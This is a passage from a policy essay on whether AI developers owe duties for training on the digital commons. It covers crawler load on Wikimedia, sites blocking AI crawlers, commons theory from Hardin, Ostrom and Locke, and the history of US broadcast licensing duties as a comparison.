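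The 65% covers all bots, including those of search engines and researchers. Petrillo and Müller explain in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that bots are hard to tell apart because anyone can pretend to be a particular crawler. They also found that some crawlers get around rate limits, and that several teams at one company may unknowingly take the same data.

More recently, Wikimedia has complained about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves. InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026) reports that, according to Wikimedia, agents it links to OpenAI made millions of automated requests to its platforms. Wikimedia suspects that these agents contributed to a partial outage of a Wikidata search service in May. A rule that covered only crawling for training might miss such traffic.

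Hosts' own choices can make the problem worse or better. In a comment on the article by Mueller and colleagues, a Wikipedia editor objected that Wikimedia had offered no public bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so developers had no more efficient way to get them than scraping. Mueller replied that bots also scrape material that Wikimedia does provide in bulk.

Smaller hosts are less able to handle the load. Eric Holscher of Read the Docs, which hosts software documentation, said that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in a month and cost the site $5,000 (quoted in Willison, 2024). Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes many open-source projects struggling with similar crawlers. Michael Weinberg surveyed libraries, museums and archives for *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (2025). Of 43 respondents,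 39 had seen a recent increase in traffic, and 27 of those blamed bots collecting AI training data. Institutions with a bot problem were probably more likely to answer, so the survey cannot show how common the problem is.

The cost of serving scrapers is the easiest harm to measure in money, because a host can count requests and check its bandwidth bill. The host can also act before anyone decides whether training is fair. The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026) reports that Wikimedia now charges companies such as Google and Meta and slows down certain scrapers.

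### Whether sites close themselves

The best-known count of new restrictions is *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits training data. They examined 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets. Within a year, restrictions had fully closed off more than 5% of the text in C4, a widely used dataset of web pages, and more than 28% of its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

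Liu has newer figures from a different sample, 202,000 sites that rank in Google's results. By August 2026, about 22,000 of them (11%) blocked at least one of 17 AI crawlers. The two counts cannot show a trend, because one measures text in a dataset and the other measures sites. Also, not every block is a considered refusal. Nearly two thirds of the sites that block Google's training control do so through a ready-made list that site owners can switch on with one click, provided by the web infrastructure company Cloudflare.

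A newspaper that blocks OpenAI's crawler is still open to its readers, and a block does not cancel an open licence. The public loses when the block also stops researchers and web archives. This happens easily because, as Noroozian and colleagues explain, robots.txt is too crude to express what a site owner objects to. Blocking also lowers the average quality of the material still open to crawlers, since reputable news sites block AI crawlers several times as often as misinformation sites do, according to research cited by Liu.

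Site owners respond very differently to AI training and deployment. Until 2026, a site could leave Google's AI Overviews only by giving up search traffic. After an order from the UK's competition regulator, Google created a setting that removes a site from the Overviews without a penalty in ordinary search, and opened it to all sites on August 31, 2026. Liu studied 14,871 sites that already blocked AI crawlers and so had the most reason to leave. A week later, Google was still citing more than 99.5% of them. A separate set of search results showed no sign of sites leaving in large numbers by mid-November.

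AI Overviews may still harm those sites. A site that leaves on its own loses its citations to a competitor, so staying can be the best choice for each site even if all of them would be better off leaving together. An individual right to opt out may therefore do little about harm from deployment. Liu suggests that payment, attribution and collective bargaining are more likely to help.

### Pollution by machine-written text

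Machine-written text can make a commons less useful even if nobody leaves. Noroozian and colleagues are especially concerned about small communities, such as minority-language editions of Wikipedia, where a few volunteers have to check plausible text for errors. The problem is hard to measure because AI-writing detectors often misjudge individual texts. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore compared average detector scores between advice and hobby communities on Reddit. They estimate that the machine-written share of posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities between 2021–22 and 2024–25. They found no such difference in comments, although their detectors could barely recognise comments by some models. The method also cannot show how much of Reddit is machine-written, because it misses any rise shared by both groups.

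Machine-written text can also add to a commons. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes WikiVault, a project that used a language model to expand articles on Korean Wikipedia. Four weeks later, the expanded articles were about 2.6 times as long as similar articles that the project had not touched, and had about twice as many views. The estimate for views is very uncertain, ranging from 6% more to nearly four times as many, and neither length nor views shows whether the new text is accurate.

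## Does using a commons create a duty?

When a crawler knocks a library's website offline, its operator should pay for the damage, whether or not using a commons creates a duty. It is harder to show that a developer owes anything when it harms nobody but makes a fortune from text that other people wrote and shared. That requires a principle explaining why benefiting from others' work creates an obligation. Economists, philosophers and campaigners for open content have offered several, and they disagree about who could claim what is owed.

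### The question Huang and Siddarth left open

In March 2023, Huang and Siddarth asked how far public data "generates obligations" to the people who created it. They argued that generative models depend on the digital commons and may degrade it, and that there is no regular process for returning value to its contributors.

They listed seven risks. Four concern the commons itself: a flood of low-quality text, the erosion of democracy through disinformation and personalised persuasion, increasingly uniform content, and weaker incentives to contribute. Two more, economic concentration and the loss or worsening of jobs, raise the question of what contributors should receive. The last is unpredictable danger from highly capable systems. They did not connect this risk to the commons or to any debt to contributors.

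The paper does not settle whether developers owe compensation. It notes that users also gain from the models, and that some of those users contributed to the commons. It describes the question as more pressing when companies use people's data against those people's interests. Its definition of a commons is also a problem, because it first describes a commons as a resource that each use diminishes but later calls digital goods non-rival. If text is non-rival, the usual argument from overuse does not apply to it.

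Huang and Siddarth saw drawbacks in all the remedies then under discussion. A tax raises the question of whether the company that trains a model or the one that deploys it should pay. Retraining workers requires guessing which skills will last. Stricter copyright would favour companies that already own data, and publishers could rewrite their standard contracts to take training rights from authors. Paying individuals is difficult because much web text is hard to trace to an owner, and such payments would reward people for spending more time online.

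They made three proposals of their own:

- A consortium would monitor the effects of generative models, audit them and set standards. Developers would fund it voluntarily, or governments would if that failed, and people from outside the companies would help to run it.
- Norms or rules would lead developers to contribute high-quality datasets to the commons, including data on how people use their models.
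- People who supply feedback or specialist data for training would receive a stake in the model or a say in its governance.

The last proposal rewards new work that a developer asks for. It gives nothing to a Reddit user whose old comments are already in the training data, although that person's claim started the argument. The other two proposals would benefit the public, but they would be just as useful if developers had paid for all their training data.

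### Preventing ruin

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) explains why herders ruin an open pasture. If ten herders share the pasture equally, each bears only a tenth of the damage an extra animal does to the grass, so a herder gains by adding one even if it does nine times as much damage as it is worth. Hardin's proposed solutions were private ownership and coercion that most of the people affected agree to, such as taxes and parking fines.

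This argument supports a rule rather than a debt. A grazing fee, for example, is meant to keep the herd small, not to repay a debt for using the field. In *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, Pollock objects that overuse cannot destroy knowledge, and argues that the problem lies in production instead. If ten people guard a city at night, one can safely take a nap, but if all ten do, the result could be disastrous. Similarly, any one reader can leave the writing of Wikipedia to others, provided enough others keep writing.

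This objection doesn't apply to Hardin's other example, pollution, because polluters put something harmful into a commons instead of taking something out. A company that publishes cheap, unreliable text keeps the revenue and leaves other people to find the mistakes. Hardin wanted laws or taxes that would make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it. But a similar tax on machine-written text would fall on its publisher, which is often a developer's customer rather than the developer.

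Elinor Ostrom argued against Hardin that people who share a resource can often save it themselves. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), describes an experiment in which eight people could each invest tokens in a shared resource. Game theory predicted that the group would invest 64 tokens in total, although it would have earned considerably more by stopping at 36. People who could not communicate invested even more than 64. When the researchers let them talk, overuse fell and earnings rose, even though nobody could enforce a promise. In field studies, 18 of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems performed well, a higher share than among government-run ones. In Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin later limited his claim to an "unmanaged commons".

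Ostrom first looked for specific rules that successful groups had in common, but the rules varied too much from place to place. She settled for eight broader regularities, which she called design principles. Of more than 100 later studies, two-thirds confirmed that lasting systems meet most of them and that failed ones do not. Wikipedia and the open web compare roughly as follows:

| Design principle | Wikipedia | The open web as a whole |
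|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Partly: the collection has clear edges, but anyone may read, copy or edit | No |
| Rules suit local conditions, and costs match benefits | Partly: language editions set many of their own rules, but heavy users can take without contributing | No |
| Most people affected can help to change the rules | Yes, for editors | No |
| Monitors answer to the users | Yes for edits, partly for crawling, no for training | Partly: hosts can read their own server logs |
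| Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders | Yes for editors; Wikimedia can also slow or block crawlers | Partly: a site can block crawlers that it recognises |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Yes among editors, not with developers | No |
| Governments respect the users' right to make rules | Partly: licences have legal force, but copyright exceptions can override them | Partly, for the same reason |
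| Small groups operate within larger ones | Yes | Partly, through technical standards bodies |

Wikipedia does well on the eight principles as a commons of editors, but badly if the commons also includes developers. The open web meets four of the principles in part and none in full. Hess and Ostrom's distinction between open access and common property explains why. Nobody has the right to exclude anyone from an open-access resource, whereas common property belongs to a defined group that can keep outsiders out. *Constructing Commons in the Cultural Environment*, in *The Wealth of the Commons*, similarly defines a commons as a system of governance, "neither a place nor a thing". On this view, a developer that crawls the open web is mostly not using a commons.

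A statute could help meet some of Ostrom's principles for governing a commons. Hosts can detect crawlers but can't see what happens to the copies, so a duty to disclose training data and let others check it would improve monitoring. A charge on heavy users would bring their costs closer to their benefits. But Ostrom's principles also call for the people affected to help make the rules, and most of the people who wrote the web's content would have no vote on a law made in Washington or Brussels.

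Hess and Ostrom point out that many developing countries nationalised forests and waters that local people had governed themselves. The old rules often lost their legal standing, and governments lacked the money and staff to keep people out, so the resources became open to all in practice. A government that declared the world's shared text a national asset could likewise weaken community rules that already work.

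The design principles describe which institutions last, not what anyone owes, so a fishing village that ignores one may be unwise without having cheated anybody.

### Commons that communities govern

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) classifies AI projects that communities run together. Its 40-cell grid crosses Ostrom's eight principles with five things that a community might share: data, computing power, models, knowledge (such as benchmarks and software tools) and energy. Ten recurring types of institution occupy parts of the grid. For example, members of a data cooperative pool their data and share the proceeds, and a group of hospitals can train a joint model without handing over patient records.

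Two collections of training data show why openness is not enough. Volunteers record speech for Common Voice and dedicate it to the public domain, so they know what they are joining. LAION-5B, a huge collection of images and captions from the web, was also open but had no system for dealing with disputes over consent and harmful content.

Garrido-Merchán concludes that a commons with only one shared layer is fragile. If a company releases a model's weights but only a few firms can afford the computing power to build the next model, those firms keep their advantage. An access duty that covered only weights would therefore achieve less than it seems to. Penalties are also weak, because communities can often do little to free-riders except exclude them.

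The grid records one researcher's judgements, not measurements. Many of the projects are also young, whereas Ostrom could study institutions that had survived for generations. The taxonomy covers how communities can govern AI themselves and does not address what a private developer owes to outsiders.

### Whether a closed model encloses anything

Hess and Ostrom divide information into ideas, artifacts and facilities. The theory of evolution is an idea, a copy of Darwin's book is an artifact, and the library that holds it is a facility. Crawlers use the capacity of facilities and copy artifacts. Training extracts something closer to ideas, along with some passages the model memorises. The host can complain about the load on its facility, and a copyright owner may be able to complain about the copying. Nobody has a similar complaint about the idea, because one person's use of it takes nothing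 from anyone else.

*The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain* (Boyle, 2003) describes the expansion of intellectual property as a new enclosure, this time of intangible things. One of Hess and Ostrom's examples is publishers that license material to libraries instead of selling it. A library keeps the paper journals it has bought, but it may lose access to the back issues of a licensed journal when it stops paying.

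A closed model is different, because the public would get nothing back if its developer deleted it. Pollock thinks the word "enclosure" encourages a false analogy between knowledge and land, and adds that the original enclosures probably did more good than harm, a claim that historians dispute.

The complaint could instead be about the model itself. Hess and Ostrom divide ownership into rights to enter, extract, manage, exclude others and sell. Anyone can enter Wikipedia and extract an article. A customer of a closed model can enter by asking it questions, but cannot extract the weights, change them or decide who else may use them. Yet the developer built the model, and keeping it private is different from restricting access to something people already shared.

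Enclosure in the full sense would require the sources to become harder to reach. That could happen if a site loses its readers and shuts down, or if the owner of an archive signs an exclusive contract with one developer. The obvious remedy for exclusive contracts is to ban them, whether the model is open or closed.

*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) argues for a right of access. They say the public produced the knowledge, so restricting a model's answers to people who can pay privatises a public benefit. They draw comparisons with patents and copyrights, which expire, and with public libraries, which serve rich and poor alike.

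Neither comparison quite fits. The expiry of copyright suggests releasing a model's weights after some years, not giving everyone free use from the first day. Each answer from a model also uses electricity and computing time, as Crowcroft and colleagues stress, so somebody has to pay for it, just as taxpayers pay for libraries. Much of their case also rests on equal opportunity in education and work, which is a serious reason for public access but would apply equally to a model trained entirely on licensed books.

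### Leaving enough for others

John Locke asked in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) how anyone could own an apple if God gave the world to everyone in common. He answered that people own their labour, and so own what they mix it with, at least where there is "enough, and as good" left for others. He gave the example of a man drinking from a river, who injures nobody because others still have a whole river to drink from.

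Copying text meets this condition, known as Locke's proviso, even better than drinking from a river does. For text alone, the proviso works as a defence for developers, who mixed their labour with shared material and left all of it behind. But Locke's theory also protects the writers, who mixed their labour with the material first. The proviso applies to unowned things, such as wild apples, so it does not cover an answer on a programming forum if its author owns it.

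In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick read the proviso as a ban on making others worse off by taking something for oneself. Nobody may take the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever they like. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals may refuse to sell it, because everyone else can still get the chemicals. A closed model looks much more like the drug than the waterhole.

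An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator is worse off, but the cause is competition, not depletion of the commons. Similarly, a baker who opens a shop across the road from a rival takes customers without using up the supply of flour.

Latecomers have a better complaint, because the first developers crawled a largely open web and many sites then shut crawlers out, as Longpre and colleagues found. A university that starts collecting now does not find "as good" a web as the early developers did. But site owners imposed these restrictions, so the argument must also assume that developers are responsible for a reaction they provoked. If they are, the fitting duty is to share the text they collected with researchers and new competitors, where copyright allows, rather than to open the model.

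### Fair play

In 1955, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed a principle that leads more directly from benefit to duty. When people limit their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to the same restraint from those who have benefited. In 1964, John Rawls developed this into a duty of fair play, which applies only if the scheme is just, its benefits depend on nearly everyone's cooperation, and the person has accepted them. For example, a town might agree to stop watering lawns during a drought. A resident who waters at night, relying on everyone else to stop, violates fair play even if the reservoir never runs dry.

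Nozick objected with a story about a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system. Each resident runs it for a day, playing records and telling stories. One man has enjoyed listening from his window, but he never asked for the broadcasts. Nozick denied that the man must give up a day when his turn comes. Otherwise, he argued, people could throw books into your house and demand payment for them.

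The objection that people owe nothing for benefits they didn't seek is strong against duties on ordinary citizens but weak against duties on AI developers. Developers write programs to find, fetch, filter and keep text from sources such as Wikipedia. In 1979, the philosopher A. John Simmons distinguished between accepting a benefit and merely receiving it, and sending out a crawler is clearly acceptance.

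Hart's and Rawls's own conditions are a bigger obstacle. Wikipedia's editors follow demanding rules, but these don't bind readers, and the licence lets anyone reuse the articles on stated terms. A developer that keeps to those terms has arguably done its part. The writer of a recipe blog isn't in a joint enterprise with the other people whose pages end up in a training set.

The fair play argument is stronger where a community has a rule and a developer evades it. Copyleft software licences contain one such rule, the share-alike condition. Botero Arcila's *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data?* describes this condition as a requirement to replenish the commons, although whether training a model triggers it is a separate legal question.

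Robots.txt is an even closer match. A crawler that ignores it benefits from the restraint of those that obey, because hosts would probably block all crawlers if none obeyed. The developer of such a crawler therefore owes restraint to the hosts and to the operators of crawlers that obey, but this argument does not show that it owes the general public a dividend.

### Reciprocity, or a gift with a bill attached

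Creative Commons proposed a looser principle in April 2025, that those who benefit from the commons and can give back should do so. Its suggestions included respecting data holders' wishes about training, giving credit, paying for infrastructure, building datasets together, and putting model weights into the commons. It rejected any compulsory one-for-one exchange and said its statement "isn't about policy or laws", so anyone who cites the statement in support of a statute is going further than Creative Commons did.

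Downes (2025) replied that he does not share in order to create an obligation: "That's not sharing, that's exchange". In his view, requiring something in return turns the commons into a marketplace, where material can become inaccessible. He argues that even if companies train on it, the commons remains as long as people keep it a commons.

Downes is surely right about his own gifts. If he wants nothing back, nobody else can demand anything on his behalf. But others shared their work on different terms, including the programmers who chose licences with a duty to share alike. Many more published a page without thinking about AI. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which surveyed AI practitioners and the public about training on public data without copyright holders' consent, suggests that some people might object because they don't think better products make up for private profit from unpaid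 work.

Downes's condition, "as long as we keep it a commons", also obscures the upkeep required. Volunteers have to keep writing and somebody has to pay for the servers. On this reading, reciprocity means contributing to that upkeep rather than repaying past gifts. That is easier to defend, but the duty then depends on whether the commons needs the help, and the evidence of lost contributions is strong for Stack Overflow and mixed elsewhere.

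Botero Arcila reaches a similar position from the study of open resources such as roads. Everyone may use a road on the same terms, but governments still charge for upkeep. She argues that open access need not mean free-riding and that rules about giving back could apply especially to the companies that gain most. The comparison works well for servers, which wear out and fill up as roads do, but less well for the text, which does neither.

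### Search engines, scholars and everyone who went to school

The principle that beneficiaries should give back if they can applies to far more than AI. Botero Arcila cites a figure that 97% of software uses open-source code, so most large banks and airlines would owe something too. So would a search engine that copies the web and sells advertising beside the results, or a historian who reads in public libraries for forty years and then charges for lectures. The writer Ian Bogost, whose books were in a training set, regards unpredictable use as one of the "facts (and pleasures)" of authorship. If AI developers owe a special duty that other beneficiaries do not, there must be a relevant difference between them.

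Scale, the most obvious possible source of a duty, is not enough to create one by itself. If reading one page creates no duty, reading a billion pages creates none either. Scale does matter for harms that build up, such as the load on a server, and it affects how much a company can afford to give. But search engines also crawl at enormous scale, so scale does not distinguish AI training from search.

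Substitution looks more promising as a basis for a duty. A traditional search engine sends readers to its sources and a historian cites them, while a chatbot's answer can replace a visit to the source. US courts have given weight to a similar distinction. As Botero Arcila recounts, Google Books won its copyright case because it turned books into a search tool that did not compete with them. Yet Wikipedia also summarises books and news reports, and hardly anyone thinks it owes compensation to the publishers of the printed encyclopedias it displaced.

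Wikipedia is different because anyone may copy and reuse the result. Control of the product may therefore matter, but it does not create a duty by itself, since the historian also controls her lectures and a search company keeps its ranking formula secret.

| Who draws on the commons | At huge scale | Replaces its sources | Keeps control of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A historian | No | Rarely | Yes |
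| A search engine that lists links | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Wikipedia, drawing on books and news | Yes | Often | No |
| A model with freely reusable weights | Yes | Often | Mostly not |
| A closed chatbot | Yes | Often | Yes |

Only the closed chatbot has all three features. There is a reason to combine them other than to single out closed chatbots. Substitution deprives the source of the readers and contributors who used to sustain it. Control prevents the source's community from taking and building on the replacement. Scale makes the loss large enough to be worth regulating. On this account, a developer that releases its weights owes less, and a search engine that starts answering questions itself owes more than it used to.

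Substitution, however, is a harm that somebody has to prove, and it comes from deploying a model, not from training it on public data. Control over a system that a billion people rely on is a reason for regulation even if the developer licensed every word of the training data. The combination therefore supports a duty on large closed chatbots, but learning from the commons provides little of that support by itself.

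One could also accept the comparison with educated people and say that they do owe something, which they give back through taxes, teaching and citation. But AI companies pay taxes too, so the dispute would then be about whether they pay enough, which is a question for tax policy in general.

### Which arguments support which duties

None of these arguments leads to a duty of safety transparency. Someone whose encyclopedia article was used to train a model has no stronger claim to know whether the model could help a terrorist than someone who contributed no training data.

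The case for audits is indirect. If developers owe something for using the commons, someone has to be able to check how they used it. That would justify inspecting crawling records and training data, but not testing how the model behaves. Access and payment have more support, although the arguments for them differ on who is owed.

| Argument | Access | Audit | Safety transparency | Payment | Who could claim it | Where support is missing |
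|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing ruin (Hardin, Ostrom) | No | Yes, of crawling and data use | No | Yes, to cover or deter damage | Hosts and contributors | Reading does not use up text, and much of the harm comes from deployment |
| Enclosure (Boyle) | Only where sources become harder to reach | No | No | No | People who lost access | The sources usually stay open |
| Access to public knowledge (Crowcroft and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | No | Everyone, including future generations | Answers cost money, and equal opportunity does much of the work |
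| Enough and as good (Locke) | Perhaps, to text collected before sites closed | No | No | Only if taking left others worse off | Researchers and later developers | Copying leaves the text in place, and site owners closed the doors |
| Fair play (Hart, Rawls) | Where a community's rules require sharing | Yes, to check compliance | No | Where the rules require it | People who follow the same rules | Most web pages belong to no joint scheme |
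| Reciprocity (Creative Commons) | One way to give back | No | No | One way to give back | The commons and those who maintain it | Some contributors want nothing back, and the principle is not a legal one |

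## Spectrum licensing: duties in exchange for public airwaves

US broadcasters have owed duties to the public since 1927 in exchange for free use of frequencies they do not own. This long history shows which kinds of duty a regulator can enforce and what can go wrong when a duty is vague.

### The bargain

By the mid-1920s, American radio stations were drowning each other out. Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, tried to keep order by refusing some applications for licences, but the courts stopped him. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting today, recounted this history in 2011. According to the FCC's *The policy and regulatory landscape*, interference made transmission virtually impossible in some cities. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which set up a bargain:

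1. Because of interference, only one station in an area can usefully have a given frequency.
2. The state chooses one station and forbids everyone else to transmit on that frequency.
3. The chosen station pays nothing for the frequency and receives it only for a fixed term, which is now eight years.
4. In return, the station must serve the public, and the state may refuse to renew its licence if it does not.

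In a May 2026 notice to broadcasters, the FCC (2026) described the second step as "picking a winner and a loser" and giving the winner a monopoly. On this view, newspapers and streaming services owe no such duty because the government has not silenced anyone for their benefit.

The third step is less generous than it used to be. Companies that bought stations from earlier licensees presumably paid for the value of the frequency, so the sellers kept much of the original gift, while the buyers still took on the duties. Broadcasters can also profit from giving frequencies back, although a trustee who sells the trust's property does not normally keep the money. When the FCC moved part of the television band to wireless broadband, the auction raised $19.8 billion, and about $10 billion went to the broadcasters that gave up spectrum.

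The 1927 Act required stations to serve "the public interest, convenience or necessity" but did not define the phrase. The Communications Act of 1934, which created the FCC, kept the wording without defining it. Section 326 of the 1934 Act forbids the FCC to censor broadcasts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) Authority Over Broadcasters' Programming* (2025) explains how the Supreme Court reconciled the two provisions in 1978. The FCC may not vet a programme before it airs, but it may consider past programmes when a licence comes up for renewal.

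### Scarcity and free speech

A law that made newspapers serve "the public interest" or lose the right to publish would plainly violate the First Amendment. Two Supreme Court decisions explain why broadcasting is different.

In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), radio networks challenged FCC rules that limited their contracts with local stations. The Supreme Court upheld the rules. It reasoned that radio, unlike other means of expression, is not open to everyone who wants to use it, so the government has to license it. It also rejected the complaint that "public interest" was too vague a standard.

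*Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969) took this reasoning further. A Pennsylvania radio station had broadcast an attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused him free time to reply. The FCC's fairness doctrine, in force since 1949, required stations to cover controversial issues and air contrasting views, and related rules gave people a chance to answer personal attacks. The Court upheld these requirements. It reasoned that nobody has a constitutional right to a licence, because far more people want to broadcast than there are frequencies, and that the government may therefore require licensees to share their frequencies with others. It concluded that the rights of viewers and listeners, rather than those of broadcasters, were "paramount".

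Five years later, the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers. Szóka and Cohn (2026) point out in *Opposition of TechFreedom to Petitions to Deny* that the Court seriously considered the argument that a few powerful owners controlled the press but still sided with the newspaper. The Court did not accept market power as a justification for imposing this duty on newspapers, although it had accepted scarcity as a justification for a similar duty on broadcasters.

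*Red Lion* also has limits. The Court said it would reconsider if the fairness doctrine reduced the amount and quality of coverage. In 1984 it held that restrictions on broadcast content must be narrowly tailored to a substantial government interest. The FCC abolished the doctrine in 1987 after concluding that it made stations more timid. Its evidence included the television journalist Dan Rather's memory of starting out at a radio station owned by a newspaper, where the radio staff worried about the FCC and the newspaper staff did not.

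### How vague duties fared

Congress had not defined the public interest, so the FCC had to. In 1946 it listed 14 kinds of programme that stations should generally offer, including religion, farming, weather and sport, but added that the list was neither complete nor fixed.

In the 1960s and 1970s the FCC turned to a procedure called ascertainment, which required station managers to ask community leaders in person about local problems. The FCC checked that each station had asked, but let it choose which problems to cover and make its own programmes about them. Some broadcasters resented being told whom to meet. Others valued the meetings, and a news director in Atlanta said they had got journalists out of the newsroom "bubble". Memories like this are the main evidence in the FCC's history that ascertainment worked, though people who spent their careers in the industry may remember its past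 fondly.

Under a guideline the FCC added in 1973, its staff could handle a television station's licence renewal without a longer review by the commissioners if the station gave at least 10% of its airtime to non-entertainment programmes. From 1976 the guideline also called for 5% local programmes and 5% news or public affairs. Stations that fell short were not automatically penalised, but they faced more scrutiny, which gave them a reason to meet the guideline.

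Deregulation began with radio in 1981 and reached television in 1984. Mark Fowler, who chaired the FCC under President Reagan, called television "a toaster with pictures" and expected viewers to punish bad stations by switching them off. The FCC dropped its percentage guidelines for programming and the requirement to formally survey community needs, but stations still had to address local issues.

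The FCC planned to rely on the public to report radio stations that failed to cover community issues, but it also wanted to let stations stop keeping the detailed programme logs that anyone making a complaint would need. In 1983 a federal appeals court found this combination "almost beyond belief". The eventual compromise required each station to list its most significant programmes on community issues every quarter.

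Stations kept these lists in a file at the studio instead of sending them to the FCC, and at renewal they ticked a box to confirm that the file was complete. The FCC therefore rarely saw a list, and the quality varied widely. KNBC in Los Angeles wrote 112 pages on one quarter, while a station in the Midwest listed a casting call for *America's Next Top Model* at a sushi lounge. When an FCC researcher asked a station in New England for its list, an employee handed over the programme schedule. Stations must now post their lists online, but in 2026 the FCC still had to remind them that a single word does not count as a description of an issue.

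The enforcement record is even weaker. In more than 75 years, the FCC granted well over 100,000 renewals and refused only four for failures in public-interest programming. An appeals court forced one of those refusals, against a station in Jackson, Mississippi, that gave less coverage to African-Americans. The last was in 1980, when a San Diego radio station lost its licence after broadcasting almost no news or public affairs.

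In the television license renewals of 2004 to 2007, challengers objected to 213 stations. By 2011, FCC staff had rejected all but 45 of the challenges without a hearing, and those 45 were still pending. A Georgetown University study found that decisions took 568 days on average.

The case of WZFM, a radio station in Virginia, shows how little broadcasting could be enough to keep a licence. In 2004 an FCC official refused to renew the station's licence because it had broadcast nothing for a year. The owner replied that an executive had switched on the transmitter ten times between 1996 and 2003 and talked for about 15 minutes each time, sometimes telling jokes. The FCC renewed the licence.

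The small number of licence refusals does not prove that the duty failed, because the threat of losing a licence might have kept stations in line. By 2011, however, about a third of commercial television stations aired no local news or less than half an hour of it a day. The FCC attributed its leniency to discomfort with judging content and doubts about its constitutional power to judge it, rather than to lazy staff. A regulator who had to decide whether a chatbot served the public interest would probably have the same doubts.

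Inspections had a different weakness. In 2010, nearly half of television stations took part in a scheme in which a private party, usually the state broadcasters' association, arranged inspections. Inspectors told the FCC which stations had passed but did not have to report failures. Stations that passed were exempt from most FCC inspections for three years. An audit duty for AI should not copy this design.

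### What changed when the duty had a number

Children's television is a better test of whether precision helps, because stations had a vague duty first and a numerical guideline later. The Children's Television Act of 1990 required stations to serve children's educational needs but set no minimum amount of programming. In 1992 the Center for Media Education, a campaign group, reported that stations were counting cartoons such as *The Jetsons* as educational. In 1996 the FCC adopted a guideline of three hours of educational programming a week. Stations also had to file quarterly reports on these programmes, whereas they kept their lists of community issues at the studio.

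The three-hour minimum made evasion harder. In 2007 the Spanish-language network Univision paid $24 million to settle a case about soap operas that its stations had counted as educational programmes for children. But the rule did not guarantee quality. A 2008 study for the advocacy group Children Now rated only 13% of the programmes that stations labelled educational as highly educational, and 23% as minimally so. The hours are easy to check, but someone still has to judge whether a programme is educational, and broadcasters had a strong incentive to choose the cheapest one that would pass.

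### The C Block rule

In 2007 the FCC attached a much more specific duty to a licence. It was preparing to auction frequencies that television stations were leaving, and Google and others had asked it to require open access. It agreed for one large part of the spectrum, the C Block, which was suitable for mobile broadband.

Under the rule, C Block licensees may not "deny, limit or restrict" a customer's choice of devices and apps, with exceptions that include reasonable network management. A licensee also may not lock handsets to its own network, disable features such as Wi-Fi, or charge customers extra because they use another company's device or app. Verizon Wireless won most of the C Block in 2008, with a bid of $4.7 billion for licences covering Hawaii and the 48 contiguous states.

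The rule may have made the licences much cheaper. *Using Auction Results to Forecast the Impact of Wireless Carterfone Regulation* (Ford, Koutsky and Spiwak, 2008) used the winning bids for other licences in this auction and one in 2006 to estimate a formula for price, based mainly on population and the amount of spectrum. By this formula, the C Block would have sold for about $7.9 billion without the rule. It sold for about $4.75 billion, a shortfall of $3.1 billion, or 40%. In two other versions of the calculation, the shortfall was about 48%.

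This estimate is less certain than the formula's close fit suggests. The formula explains 98% of the variation in the logarithm of price among the other licences, but the C Block was the only block of its size in the data as well as the only one with the rule. The estimate therefore includes the effect of anything else that was unusual about the block. Ford and his co-authors worked for the Phoenix Center, a Washington policy institute that had published a paper critical of such rules in 2007. They acknowledge that lower revenue does not make the policy a failure. The FCC had expected that the rule might reduce bids and considered it worthwhile anyway.

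If the estimate is roughly right, taxpayers paid for open access, because Verizon bought its licences at a discount. An example from the same study shows why timing matters. Suppose a company expects a licence to bring in $100 and needs to spend $25 on a network. If it wants a 10% return, it can pay about $66 for the licence. If it knows before the auction that a rule will reduce its income to $60, it will bid about $30 and still earn nearly 10%. If the rule comes after it has paid $66, it loses $31. An access duty imposed on existing AI models would be like the late rule. Developers would therefore have much more reason to fight it than Verizon had, though that does not make the duty wrong.

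The C Block rule soon had a test. Verizon charged its customers a monthly fee for tethering, which means using a phone to connect a laptop or another device to the internet. In April 2011 it asked the operator of an app store to hide 11 apps that let customers tether without paying the fee, and the operator did so. The FCC started asking questions that October and settled the case in July 2012. Under the settlement, described in the FCC's *Cellco Partnership d/b/a Verizon Wireless* (2012), Verizon had to:

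- tell the operator that it no longer objected to the apps;
- have lawyers review its communications with app stores about the availability of particular apps;
- report any violation within 15 days of discovering it, for two years;
- pay $1.25 million to the Treasury as a "voluntary contribution".

The payment was less than 0.03% of Verizon's bid, and the settlement included no finding that Verizon had broken the rule. Shortly before the settlement, Verizon had also stopped charging customers on usage-based plans for tethering, but customers on unlimited plans still had to pay. Customers who wanted one of the apps therefore did get a remedy, but it came about 15 months late.

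The television standard rarely achieved even that. The FCC could find out whether Verizon had asked a store to hide 11 named apps without judging whether the apps were any good. Both duties came with a licence, so the licence alone cannot explain why one was easier to enforce.

### The 2026 review of ABC's licences

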